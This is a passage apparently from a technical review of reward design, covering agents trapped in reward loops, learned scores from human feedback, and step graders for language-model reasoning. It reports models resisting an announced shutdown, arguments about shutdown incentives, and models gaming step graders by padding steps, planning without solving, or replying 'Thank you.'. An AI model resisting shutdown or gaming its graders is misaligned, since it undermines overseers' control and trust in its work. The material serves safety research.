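Theorem 1 of the paper covers proxies that mix up a state's true score with its value, meaning the prospects it offers. Write V(s) for how much an agent that starts in s and follows the best policy can expect to gain in total compared with the long-run average. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, and with the common state set to 0, the goal has a value of about 99 and the means about 97. Someone who judges states by how promising they are would rate the two almost equally, although their true scores are 100 and −1. A proxy r̂ conflates score and value to degree β if, apart from a positive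 scale factor c and a constant k,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V

with β above 0 and at most 1. The theorem then runs as follows. Take any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy score has a true average of −1.

In the example, the proxy score of 5 corresponds to a β of about 0.06, and a β just above 0.02 would already trap the agent. The proof uses stricter conditions, with ε below β/3 and M above 9/β². For β = 0.06, this means a prize above 2,500. These conditions guarantee the trap, but a smaller prize may also trap the agent.

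The theorem applies only to this three-state world, but Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that they expect to make other environments vulnerable:

- Some states have a high true score, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true scores are well below average.

They leave a general theorem to later work and say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, so their examples only illustrate the mechanism. In one, an AI therapist treats patients who wash their hands compulsively. A standard treatment asks the patient to resist the urge for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. If the score rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist scores best by repeating the one-minute exercise. In a recorded case from the video game *Montezuma's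 Revenge*, an agent with a score learned from human feedback also stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to a key.

The potential-based repair works in the three-state world. If there is no discounting and the means has a potential of 5 while the other two states have 0, waiting at the means earns only the task's own −1 per step, and the intended policy is best again.

### Shutdown as the end of a run

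When a person switches an agent off, the run ends early, and the agent loses whatever it would have earned in the remaining steps. Suppose the cleaning robot has finished the floor and someone wants to switch it off at step 60. Under the state score, the remaining 40 steps are worth 200 points, so blocking the switch raises the return if doing so loses the robot fewer than 200 points. Under the net-change score, the robot has no reason to resist once the floor is clean, because it has nothing more to earn. If dirty patches are left, it still gains by staying on.

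Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extend this reasoning to agents in unfamiliar situations in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They suppose that training has taught an agent a per-step score, and that many different scores would have produced the same behaviour in training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move on to other states. If a score makes shutting down best, swapping the points for the shut-down state with those for a state the agent can keep revisiting gives another possible score. Shutting down is no longer best under that new score, as long as future points are discounted only slightly. With n such states, at least n out of every n + 1 possible scores favour avoiding shutdown.

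Counting how many scores favour each choice is informative about a real agent only if training is equally likely to produce any of those scores. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects that assumption, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it saw no albino snakes in training. Thorstad adds that a request to shut down is itself evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares what people want should expect less from continuing. This second argument doesn't apply to the robot above, which gets 5 points per step whatever anyone asks. The disagreement is therefore largely about what scores or goals advanced agents will have.

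The experiments are also mixed. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that when Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms in a small world with interruptions, A2C learned to resist shutdown and Rainbow allowed it. Thorstad discusses a test in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of cases. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. The models may have been trying to finish their assigned task, so the results don't show that they sought longer runs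 for their own sake.

If a designer makes every score negative and gives zero for being off, the agent's best policy is to shut down as soon as possible, as with the robot and the stairs. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 result of this kind by Martin and colleagues. Such an agent is fairly safe but does no useful work.

Rewarding steps towards shutdown can fail in the other direction, by giving the agent a reason to stay on. Marklund and colleagues point out that if a person wants an agent to shut down, the preparations for shutdown are a means to that end. If the score rewards those preparations, the agent may score higher by continuing to prepare than by shutting down. With 0.2 points per step for being ready to shut down, 10 points for shutting down and γ = 0.99, the waiting inequality applies unchanged, and the agent stays on.

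### Episodes that the agent cannot usefully prolong

One structural answer is to stop anything after a certain point from adding to the total. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter developed this idea as Boxed Myopic AI in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). The agent's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its output and awards points. The agent maximises only the points in the current episode, a run with a fixed maximum length, and the operator can't leave without ending the episode.

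The agent might persuade the operator to do something for it in the outside world, such as stopping someone from switching off its computer next week. But the operator could act only after leaving the room, when the agent can earn no more reward in that episode. A discount of γ = 0.99 would still give such later gains some weight, whereas the end of the episode gives them none.

The arrangement doesn't stop the agent from gaming the score inside the room, for instance by flattering the operator. If the agent loses points when the operator leaves early, it also has a reason to keep the operator in the room until the last step. The arrangement is better suited to an agent that gives advice or answers questions than to a robot that has to clean a house, because the house is part of the outside world.

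The agent must also learn correctly which events affect its points. A model in which points depend on events outside the room could fit all past experience just as well as a correct one. Cohen and colleagues therefore have the agent favour models that need less memory, on the assumption that modelling the outside world takes more. They prove their guarantee for an idealised agent in the long run, so it gives little indication of how soon an agent trained with current methods would behave this way.

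### Removing preferences between runs of different length

Thornley and colleagues take a different approach. They want agents to have preferences between runs of the same length, such as more coins over fewer, but none between runs of different lengths, even if an agent can change the length of its run. They define preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers one run to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

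Such an agent violates the completeness axiom. If it were indifferent between the two runs, adding a coin to the longer one would make it prefer that run, but it still has no preference. No single number for each run can represent these preferences, so the designer can't produce them by adding up an ordinary per-step score within one run.

Their training score, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), covers a series of runs in worlds that look identical to the agent. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

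λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most coins the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m means that a long run with more coins available gives no more reward than a short one. The factor in λ lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen too often.

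Suppose there are two lengths, λ = 0.9, and the agent always collects everything available, so c/m = 1. After one short run, a second short run earns about 0.95 and a long one about 1.05. Over 32 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns a total of about 15.9, while one that tosses a coin each time earns a total of about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected return chooses evenly between the lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

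Thornley and colleagues argue that a deployed agent trained this way wouldn't toss a coin before allowing shutdown, because in the real world each action leads to a range of possible run lengths. Under further conditions that they consider plausible for advanced agents, the agent would treat the probabilities of those lengths as fixed. It would act like a person who is certain that they can't change when they will die, so it would never give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown.

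The first experiments used simple agents in small grids with coins and a button that delayed the end of the run. The agents learned both behaviours, and did not need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 unseen ones. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins that the agent collected, given the run length it chose. They measured neutrality as how evenly the agent chose between lengths, where the maximum for two lengths is 1. Agents trained with the PPO algorithm scored 0.74 on usefulness and 0.75 on neutrality, and those trained with A2C scored 0.75 and 0.77. Their usefulness was 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) higher than that of agents trained with an ordinary score, perhaps because random choices reduced overfitting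 to the training grids.

The researchers also trained language models on written descriptions of such grids with five possible answers. One model reached the maximum of 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality. In a harder test, the models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown occurred. According to an online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the average probability of accepting the loss fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accepting it was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards. This is encouraging because the models had not trained on such choices. But an agent that fitted the theory would never accept the loss, and these are small models answering multiple-choice questions.

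Thorstad objects that the method sacrifices too much performance. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects 100, while a neutral one chooses each half the time and averages 50.5. This loss grows without limit as the long run offers more coins, yet the neutral agent's usefulness score stays at its maximum because it is based only on comparisons between runs of the same length. Thornley and colleagues reported a small "shutdownability tax", but they were measuring the extra training the agents needed, whereas Thorstad is measuring the coins they give up.

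Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness. They chose the other measure because an agent that maximised expected coins would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how likely that resistance is, and Thorstad finds the existing arguments on that point weak. It also depends on which endings count as shutdown in training. If a flat battery counts, a neutral cleaning robot has no reason to spend any steps recharging.

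## Per-step scores learned from human feedback

A designer who can't write down a good per-step score can try to learn one from people. Someone watches the robot and judges which behaviour is better, a program searches for per-step scores whose totals would explain those judgements, and the robot then maximises the total. This method assumes that people judge behaviour by adding up per-step scores. If they judge it some other way, the learned numbers aren't really per-step scores, and a robot that adds them up may find that it can raise its total by looping or delaying.

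### Fitting a score to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method to agents built from large neural networks. A person sees two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. A neural network gives a score to every time step. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

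P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 4 points gives 98%. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a standard learning algorithm trains the agent on the current scores, and the person compares new clips of its behaviour.

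With 700 comparisons, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real score. The one-legged Hopper robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, although nobody had written a score for backflips.

The formula depends only on the difference between two totals, so when both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every per-step score changes no prediction. Comparisons between such clips therefore can't determine the constant, and Christiano and colleagues set the average score to zero. That choice matters only if the agent can affect how long its run lasts.

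Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a choice between 10 and 11 points produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. In the submarine game Seaquest, their comparisons failed to capture how many more points an agent earns for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. Under the logistic formula, the size of a difference can be inferred only from how often people pick the worse clip, which they do more often when the two clips are close in score.

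Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that these gaps can matter even with unlimited data. When people judge clips by their total scores, their comparisons may still fail to identify a score with the right best policies if people never make mistakes, if runs can differ in length, or if each clip shows only one step.

### What people judge in a clip

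Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to choose the clip in which better things happened, and to judge only by events they had seen. These instructions fit the assumption that people compare the clips' total scores, but the contractors didn't follow them strictly. In the racing game Enduro, where the aim is to pass other cars, they tended to reward any progress towards passing one. This helped because an agent exploring at random rarely passes a car. The agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own score.

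Suppose the cleaning robot has finished and should return to its charger, losing 1 point per step until it arrives. Without discounting, the value V of a position is then minus its distance from the charger. In each of the clips below, the robot drives for two steps, so the total score is always −2. A viewer might instead add the prospects at the end of the clip to the total, or judge how far the robot fell short of the best driving. Knox and colleagues call this shortfall regret:

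regret = V(start) − [ total score + V(end) ]

| Clip | Distance from charger | Total score | Total plus prospects at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches from nearby | 5, then 3 | −2 | −5 | 0 |
| Retreats from nearby | 5, then 7 | −2 | −9 | 4 |
| Approaches from far away | 20, then 18 | −2 | −20 | 0 |

Under the total-score formula, a viewer is equally likely to choose a robot that approaches the charger from nearby and one that retreats from nearby. If the formula uses prospects or regret instead, the viewer chooses the approaching robot 98% of the time. The prospects and regret formulas disagree when the approaching robot starts far away. A viewer who cares about prospects prefers the retreating robot, since it is still closer to the charger, while a viewer who cares about the quality of the driving prefers the approaching one.

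When outcomes depend on chance, regret uses the average result of each action. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a poor choice even in a clip where the ticket wins, whereas the lucky buyer scores higher under the total-score formula. Knox and colleagues also imagine one car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The second car loses points for the scrape, so the first has the higher total, but the researchers suspect most people would prefer the second.

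To test this, they collected people's comparisons of clips from a grid-world task. The regret formula predicted these choices better than the total-score formula did, and scores learned with it led to policies that served people's interests better. They also prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to identify a score with the same best policies as the true one. The result is evidence against the total-score formula, but it is weaker evidence on whether people judge the choices in a clip or the prospects at its end, because regret reflects both. The regret formula also assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

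When two complete runs have the same starting state and no randomness, regret and total score give the same predictions, because there are no later steps to judge. Showing people whole runs would therefore remove much of the problem, but it would take more of their time. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame.

### Praise and blame as messages

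People can also score each step directly, by praising or scolding an agent as it acts. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Mark Ho and colleagues found that this feedback often reflects how good an action is compared with the best one available, rather than the immediate score. If an agent treats the feedback as a score and adds it up, it can have a reason to stay in states that are worth nothing. Ho and colleagues published a related paper in 2019, titled *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*.

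Suppose a trainer gives a robot +1 for each step towards its charger and −0.5 for each step away. Each score is clear feedback on a single step, so the trainer has no reason to make the penalty as large as the reward. But a robot that adds up the scores without discounting gains 0.5 points each time it steps forward and back, so it can keep increasing its total without ever reaching the charger.

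Feedback that is mostly positive causes a similar problem. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone found that agents trained on such feedback fell into loops, and that heavy discounting prevented this. Suppose the trainer's feedback averages +0.2 per step while the robot wanders, and reaching the charger earns +1 and ends the run. By the inequality for waiting, the robot keeps wandering whenever γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0, it ignores later praise and takes whichever action the trainer likes best now.

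Such extreme discounting would fail with most ordinary scores, but it can work with human feedback if the trainer has already considered each action's consequences. An agent that also adds up later feedback counts those consequences more than once.

### When the learned score is really a value

Marklund and colleagues work out what happens when people choose by total plus prospects but the learning program assumes that they choose by total alone. Take two clips that start in the same state s and show a single move, to state x in one and to state y in the other. The points for s are the same in both clips, so the person's choice depends on V(x) − V(y). The program's score for s cancels too, which leaves r̂(x) − r̂(y), where r̂ is the learned score. The program therefore fits the choices best when

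r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y)

Theorem 2 extends this to all the states in a world. Suppose every comparison has this form and the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states. As the number of comparisons grows without limit, the learned score of every state approaches its value V plus a constant. The program has learned how promising each state is, but treats that as the number of points the agent earns there.

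Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state world in which an agent passes through a means to reach a prize of M points. If ε is the chance of reaching the means on each attempt, and

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

then every policy that maximises the average learned score has a true average of −1, the worst possible. At ε = 0.01, any prize above about 1.01 points is enough.

With a prize of 100 points and the same state values as before, an agent that waits at the means earns about 97 learned points per step, while one that keeps moving on to the prize averages about 1.9. The means has a value of 97 only because the prize is one step away, yet an agent that waits there for 50 steps collects about 4,850 points without ever taking the prize.

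The exact result depends on clips of a single move, but Christiano and colleagues used clips of 15 to 60 time steps. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of score and value. Marklund and colleagues expect this mixture to cause the same harm, since even a slight mixture can trap the agent in their example world. They assume that people choose between clips by total score plus future prospects, but don't test this on human choices.

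The result also depends on the program scoring states rather than moves. A program that scored moves could fit the same choices by giving the move from s to x a score of V(x) − V(s), since both clips start in s. Those scores would cancel around any loop, as the net-change scores did. We can't tell from the choices which version is right, so the design of the network partly determines whether the agent has a reason to wait. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues both used networks that scored what was on the screen and did not take the agent's action as input.

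### A ladder, a window and a dropped ball

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. The agents first imitated an expert, then trained to increase a score learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips. In most runs, a program made the comparisons by choosing the clip with more game points. The researchers then stopped updating the score networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned score rose while the game score collapsed.

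Marklund and colleagues describe two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can earn the points for the key only once, while it can collect the learned score at the top of the ladder on every step. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests to Marklund and colleagues that the network also rewarded near misses, a fault they distinguish from confusing score with value.

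The comparisons in these cases probably came from a program, although the cases look like examples of people rewarding what might happen later. Ibarz and colleagues took the network from the best of several runs, and they appear to have had only one run per game with human comparisons. A program that counts the game points inside a clip doesn't take into account what might happen afterwards.

Ibarz and colleagues point instead to the timing of the learned scores, which matched the game's scores well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. An agent can exploit points that arrive at the wrong moment. Suppose every clip that shows the key also shows the 25 steps leading up to it. A network that gives 100 points for the key and one that gives 4 points for each of those steps predict the same total. They differ only when an agent stops on the way, because the second network then keeps giving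 it 4 points per step for as long as it stays.

The runs with human comparisons are better evidence of how people judge. The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning. They were again supposed to judge only what they could see, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", in which agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then sometimes gain by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit, just as dumping dirt allows an agent to collect it again.

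Human comparisons gave clearly worse results than comparisons made by the program in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better results only in Beamrider. Judging prospects caused only part of the shortfall. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, and tests with artificial mistakes showed that this error rate was enough to seriously harm results in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the contractors also penalised deaths, which the game itself does not, and the agent became passive.

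Ibarz and colleagues found persistent gaming only when they stopped updating the score network. If comparisons continue during training, people can mark down a new trick once the agent uses it often. Christiano and colleagues had already found in Pong that when people gave comparisons only at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical volleys.

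Continued feedback requires someone to keep judging the agent for as long as it learns. That person must also be able to spot the trick in a short clip, and a 1.7-second clip of the agent at the top of a ladder may look like a pause on the way to the key.

### Separating the score from the prospects

Some methods change the formula for people's choices so that the program no longer has to account for a clip's prospects by assigning points. Marklund and Van Roy proposed the formula that adds prospects to the total in 2024. A program that uses it needs an estimate of what people expect to happen after each clip, because the same choice can reflect a high score or good prospects. The regret formula also needs estimates of value, which it takes from the score that the program is learning.

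A simpler method doesn't recover a score at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, start from the advantage of an action, which is the amount by which it changes the expected return compared with the best action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The best action has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. So if people choose between clips by regret, a program designed to fit per-step scores will fit advantages instead.

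Mistaking an advantage for a score is much safer than mistaking a value for one. Potential-based shaping with V as the potential produces scores that average to the advantage, so using advantages as scores leaves the best policies unchanged. No single step can earn a positive score, so no loop can earn a positive total.

Errors in the learned advantages can bring the loops back. On the way to the charger, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has −2. Suppose the learned advantages are all 1.5 too high, an error that comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal. A step forward now scores 1.5 and a step back −0.5, so a robot that maximizes their sum gains 1 point from every round trip and can keep scoring without ever reaching the charger. A robot that always takes the action with the highest learned advantage still drives straight to the charger, because 1.5 is more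 than −0.5.

Knox and colleagues show that adding up learned advantages changes an agent's behaviour only if the best action in some state has a learned advantage other than zero. The harm then depends on how much score the agent can collect by repeating a loop. They conclude that adding up does little damage once a designer has dealt with this error, but that choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step is simpler and better. Their experiments used artificial comparisons generated from the regret formula, so the results depend on people judging by regret, an assumption the experiments did not test.

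The same paper reinterprets how developers have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare replies, a network learns a score from their choices, and training then improves each reply as if no further turns would follow, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This is hard to justify if the network has learned a per-step score for a long conversation, since a reply can affect the rest of it. It makes sense if people judged how good each reply was as a choice, because the best reply is then the one with the highest advantage.

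*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes another way to avoid a learned total. It compares two runs by how likely the agent's own policy is to produce each of them:

P(run 1 preferred) = π(run 1)^α / (π(run 1)^α + π(run 2)^α)

Here π(run) is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to the actions in the run, and α is a positive constant that controls how sharply the prediction responds to the difference. Training on the comparisons makes the actions in preferred runs more probable. This part of the method produces no per-step score that an agent could collect by waiting, but it doesn't show whether people preferred a run for its results or its prospects.

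It is still uncertain how well any of these methods would prevent such loops in larger systems. The direct comparison between regret and totals, from 2022, used a grid world. Marklund and colleagues published their theorems at a conference in 2026 but didn't test a remedy. They think perfectly separating what people want from what they expect may be too difficult, and they leave open how often the fault appears in real environments and how to reduce it.

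## Language models graded step by step

A language model that solves a mathematics problem writes out its reasoning in steps, and developers can train a second model to score each step. The sum of those scores is the answer's return. But the language model can change the number of scores in the sum by writing more or fewer steps.

### From a written answer to a run

At each time step, the state is the problem and everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next step of reasoning. Software divides the text into steps, such as at every blank line. A step grader, which researchers call a process reward model, scores each step based on the text up to the end of that step. If each score is between 0 and 1 and the scores are added without discounting, an answer of n steps can earn at most n points.

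Suppose a problem takes five steps to solve and the grader gives each sound step 0.9 points, so the solution earns 4.5. If the model then restates its result 20 times and each restatement also gets 0.9, the answer earns 22.5. The model can repeat a correct statement without resetting anything, unlike the cleaning robot, which had to dump a patch of dirt before it could collect it again.

The grader's training labels determine what it measures. For the PRM800K dataset, people marked the correctness of individual steps. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution several times from a given point, and labels the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, meaning its expected contribution to the final answer.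 Neither kind reliably penalises padding, because a restatement can be correct without being needed, and an empty remark after a promising start doesn't lower the chance of reaching the right answer.

According to Liu and colleagues, step graders are often better than whole-answer graders at picking the best of several finished answers. The advantage is less clear when the scores train the model. Scores for the final result can then work better, and models may game a step grader severely. Training changes the model's answers to raise their scores, which doesn't happen when the grader only picks among finished answers.

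### Thinking without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, identify summing the step scores as the main cause of this gaming. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on PRM800K to separate correct steps from incorrect ones. The resulting grader picked a correct answer from 1,024 candidates for 62.6% of problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. It also achieved the best average score yet on a test of finding the first error in a solution. Given these results, a poor grader does not obviously explain the gaming.

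They used the grader to train three base models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table shows one answer from training, in which the first three steps plan an approach and the other six carry it out with several errors. If we leave out the baseline and a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, training makes steps with positive credit more probable and steps with negative credit less probable.

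| Step | Content | Score | Credit: sum from here on | Credit: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
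| 9 | solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Training on the sum of the step scores makes all three thinking steps more probable and all six solution steps less probable, including the two that the grader scored well. If the model had stopped after step 3, it would have earned 2.71 points instead of 2.54. A grader can find little wrong with a plan but can find an error in any line of a calculation, so a model that often makes mistakes scores better by planning and never calculating.

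Cheng and colleagues call this behaviour "only thinking, not solving". In one of their examples, the problem is to find the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. The model wrote seven steps with headings, the last about combining the results into a final value, but never calculated that value.

Training under the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, compared with 39.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. Training collapsed just as early when the model also received a point for a correct final answer on a tenth of the problems. The published curves for the sum cover only the Qwen2.5-Math models, but they are strong evidence that summing the scores contributed to the collapse, because the same models trained successfully with the same grader once the researchers changed how its scores were combined.

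### Training on the worst step

Researchers who use a step grader to choose among finished answers commonly rate each answer by its lowest-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues brought this rule into training. If step w has the lowest score in the answer, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = r_w if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w

The last column of the table applies this formula. Steps up to the worst one are all penalized for leading to it, and steps after it have no effect. Adding another good step can't raise the minimum, so padding doesn't increase the score.

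In practice, they used a smoother version, which needs only a change to the scores before the usual program adds them up:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

The fraction is a weight, largest for the lowest score, and the constant T controls how strongly that score dominates. At T = 0.1, the value used in the paper, the nine adjusted scores add up to about −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70.

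They compared three sources of points: the grader alone, verified final answers alone, and the grader together with verified answers for 10% of the problems. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, on the five benchmarks for the best version of the model saved during training.

| Base model | Before training | Grader, minimum | Verified answers | Grader, minimum, plus 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
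| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With the minimum, training on the grader's scores worked about as well as training on verified answers, and it reached the same accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark in only around 30% as many steps. Adding some verified answers gave the best result for every model. The largest gain, from 49.3 to 53.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is less solid than it looks because nearly all of it comes from a single benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average of the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. Qwen2.5-7B's gain is spread over those four, with no contribution from AMC23.

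The verified answers also made training more stable. With the grader alone, taking the minimum delayed gaming but didn't prevent it. Cheng and colleagues plotted a run in which the grader's score kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and they saw the same problem in every experiment that relied on the grader alone.

### Answers of one step or none

When an answer's score was the minimum of its step scores, the failures made answers shorter instead of longer. In the most common one, the model replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing. The grader scores each step from the text before it, so it can't take into account that no solution will follow, and a polite remark contains no mistake. Using the minimum probably contributes, since each further step can lower an answer's score but can't raise it.

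In another failure, the model wrote its whole solution as one step. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the baseline, a typical score that training subtracts so that only better-than-usual answers become more likely. One version subtracted the average step score of the other answers once for every step. If two answers each total 0.6 points and the baseline is 0.1 per step, an answer with three steps keeps 0.3 points and one with six keeps none. The model therefore learned to leave out the blank lines that divided its text into steps. One such answer gave the length of a triangle's median as √545 when the correct length is 30, and the grader could give only one score for the whole solution. Subtracting the baseline per token, regardless of the number of steps, removed this incentive.

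*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) later found similar limits when it reused the minimum with two graders, one trained with human labels and one without. It reports that the model trained from Qwen2.5-7B gamed both graders before training ended. Results were much better with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where training on the grader that used no human labels gave an average accuracy 4 points higher than training on verified answers.

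*PRPO* (2026) objects that taking the minimum discards most of the grader's scores, especially the high ones. Its experiment scored each step relative to the average step score and gave no points for the final answer, and the model's answers shrank to short, meaningless strings. Once a typical step can score below zero, writing fewer steps can earn a higher total than writing more, as with the robot and the staircase.

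### Clipped and differenced scores

About six months before *Stop Summation*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite failure, padding, in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on the sum of its step scores plus 5 points for a correct final answer. Their grader learned from automatic labels, which came from eight attempts to finish the solution from each step.

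The model began to write large numbers of very short steps, some containing only a word or an emoji. In one answer, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps, such as "Step ready", scored only between 0.12 and 0.20, but each still added to the answer's total, which reached 146.42. At 0.15 points each, 34 empty steps are worth more than a correct answer.

Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems. Training on correct final answers alone raised it to 30.6%.

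Gao and colleagues tested two familiar remedies on artificial answers made by padding a correct solution. With a fixed penalty per step, adding empty steps or repeating a step from the middle still raised the score a lot. Dividing each score by the number of steps stopped those gains, but repeating the last sentence enough times still raised the total above that of the original solution. In an average, easy steps can hide a bad one. Three steps that score 1 and one that scores 0 average 0.75, and six more steps that score 1 raise the average to 0.9. In *ScalePRM* (2025), step counts grew steadily during training even though 40% of the model's score came from the average step score and the rest from a verdict on the whole answer.

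Two new formulas worked better. The first clips the scores:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. At η = 0.9, the five real steps in the example would earn 0, and a step that the grader scores at 0.12 would earn −0.78. No step can earn more than 0, so padding can only lose points. Since a long, honest solution can lose points too, the reward for a correct answer has to be large enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

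The second formula gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one's:

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁

The last step gets 0, and the one before it keeps its full score. If the grader scores five steps at 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the new scores are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the first step's original score. The original scores between the first and last steps cancel out, as happened when the robot lost a point for each dump, so the total stays at 0.98 however many steps follow.

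This method adds each difference to the reward one step earlier than potential-based shaping does. The differences from step k to the end sum to exactly rₖ, so each step gets credit for its own grade and the final answer, but not for later steps' grades. In effect, the grader's scores have a discount factor of 0, while the final answer has a discount factor of 1. A good plan therefore no longer gets credit for a long string of easy steps after it.

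Both formulas stopped the collapse that the raw sum had caused. Accuracy was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differences and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% when only final answers were graded. Across six models, using both changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 points relative to that baseline. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable token, using both improved all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Even with these repairs, the benefit of adding a step grader was small.

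### Scores for turns and tool calls

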